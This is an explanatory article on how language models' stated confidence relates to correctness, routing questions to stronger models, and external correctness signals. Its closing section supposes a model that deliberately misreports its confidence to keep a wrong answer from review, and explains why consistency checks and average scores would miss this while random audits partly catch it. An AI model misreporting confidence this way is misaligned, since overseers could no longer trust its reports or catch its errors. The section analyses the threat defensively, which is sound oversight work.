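A model's stated confidence may partly reflect how ready it is to keep an answer. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), eight models answered questions and rated their confidence before learning that they could withdraw their answers. Across 46 combinations of model, test, prompt and rating format, stated confidence predicted whether a model would keep its answer better than whether the answer was right, with an average AUC difference of 0.16. For option probabilities, the two AUCs did not reliably differ.

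Some gap would appear even if the models only withdrew answers below a cut-off. For four models that don't reason before answering, Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that option probabilities could explain. The remainder predicted the models' decisions (median AUC 0.64) but not whether their answers were right (0.49).

This favours using option probabilities rather than stated confidence to decide whether to act, at least for models of this kind. For models that reason first, stated confidence identified right answers better than option probabilities did in four of seven comparisons. In those cases, the option probabilities may miss uncertainty that appears earlier in the reasoning.

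### Routing questions to a stronger model

Some systems use a form of **routing** that sends a question to a small model first and passes it to a larger one if the small model seems unsure. Pishehvar and colleagues point out that escalation helps most with questions of middling difficulty, which the small model gets wrong and the large one gets right. On the hardest questions both models may fail, so the small model's chance of being wrong is not quite the right measure for deciding what to escalate, and the answers with the lowest confidence may not be the best ones to pass on.

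In *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026) tested routing with pairs of small models from three families. They measured confidence as the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely options.

| Task | AUC for finding errors the larger model would correct | Accuracy gain over escalating a random half |
|---|---|---|
| Topic classification | 0.71 | 2.5–5.6 points |
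| Reading comprehension | 0.61 | 1.4–4.7 points |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 0.51 | Reliable for one family only, 1.1 points |

On the knowledge questions, the small models were often confident and wrong. Routing half the questions by confidence gave an accuracy of 20–25%, while perfect routing would have corrected enough errors to reach 33–36%.

Ranking different kinds of question together can lead to some kinds being escalated more often than others. When Hossen and colleagues ranked English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu questions together, the share escalated differed by up to 30 percentage points between languages. Ranking each language separately removed the gap with little loss of overall accuracy. All the models they tested had 4 billion parameters or fewer, so larger ones may route better.

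Better training can greatly reduce the number of questions that need to go to a stronger model. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* compares two methods of training a model to report confidence, using a cut-off meant to keep accuracy within 2% of what sending every question to the stronger model would achieve. One method required sending 83% of questions and the other only 33%, while overall accuracy stayed at about 82–83%, the same as sending every question.

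### The case for external signals

Information from outside the model can help overseers judge whether an answer is correct without any self-report. In *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026) keep a set of past questions and record whether the model answered each correctly. For a new question, they find the most similar past ones and give their results to a small classifier, along with the model's usual confidence scores. The classifier consistently predicted correctness better than the confidence scores alone. The method requires no access to the model's internals and adds little computation.

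An external signal may measure only difficulty. In one arithmetic test, Pishehvar and colleagues found that a rule based on the number of digits and operations matched a measure of agreement between ten sampled answers. On school mathematics problems, the agreement measure did add information, and it identified the small model's errors with an AUC of 0.87. But the large model was only about 12 times the size of the small one. If compute per answer is proportional to model size, a system that takes ten samples per question would use less compute than always using the large model only if it escalated fewer than one question in six.

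Past results can also mislead when the questions change. A signal based on stored outcomes had an AUC of 0.91 on one set of questions and 0.52 on another. Pishehvar and colleagues had predicted this drop because, in the first set, similarity between questions mostly reflected difficulty.

Signals from inside a model can also be more useful than its stated confidence. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) compared eight methods on small models, and trained probes and token probabilities were better for routing than stated confidence. But people who use a model through a company's service often can't see its internal activity, and sometimes they can't see its token probabilities either. For them, past results and stated confidence together are probably the best starting point.

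### A model that misreports on purpose

None of these experiments tested a model that was trying to mislead its overseers. Kumaran's results show that stated confidence can track something other than correctness, but they aren't evidence of deceit. The claims below are therefore inferences from how self-reports work.

Neither ratings nor comparisons protect against a model that deliberately misreports its confidence to keep a wrong answer from being reviewed. The model could rate the answer at 99% or choose it in every comparison. Combining the two formats doesn't help, because the model could also choose the answer over reference answers with an excellent record.

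The usual consistency checks wouldn't catch a model that always ranks the same wrong answer first. Swapping the order of two answers and looking for circular choices can reveal noise and bias, but this model would choose the same answer in both orders and make no circular choices.

Average scores such as the AUC would barely reveal a single wrong answer that the model had moved to the top of its ranking. If the ranking were otherwise perfect, the AUC would fall from 1 to 0.9975 in the batch with 400 errors. In the batch with 20 errors it would fall to 0.95, which would still look excellent.

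Random checks offer some protection because the model can't avoid them by changing its reports. If reviewers check the 100 lowest-ranked answers, they will never see the one at the top. If they check the 50 lowest and another 50 at random from the remaining 950, they have a 5% chance of seeing it. In the batch with 20 errors, they would still find the other 19. If the model misplaced one answer this way in each of 20 batches, they would have about a 66% chance of finding at least one. They still couldn't tell from that answer alone whether the model had misled them or made an honest mistake.

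A probe might help, but a probe trained on ordinary mistakes may not detect deliberate ones. If a single wrong answer could do serious harm, someone should check each answer by other means, regardless of the model's stated confidence.
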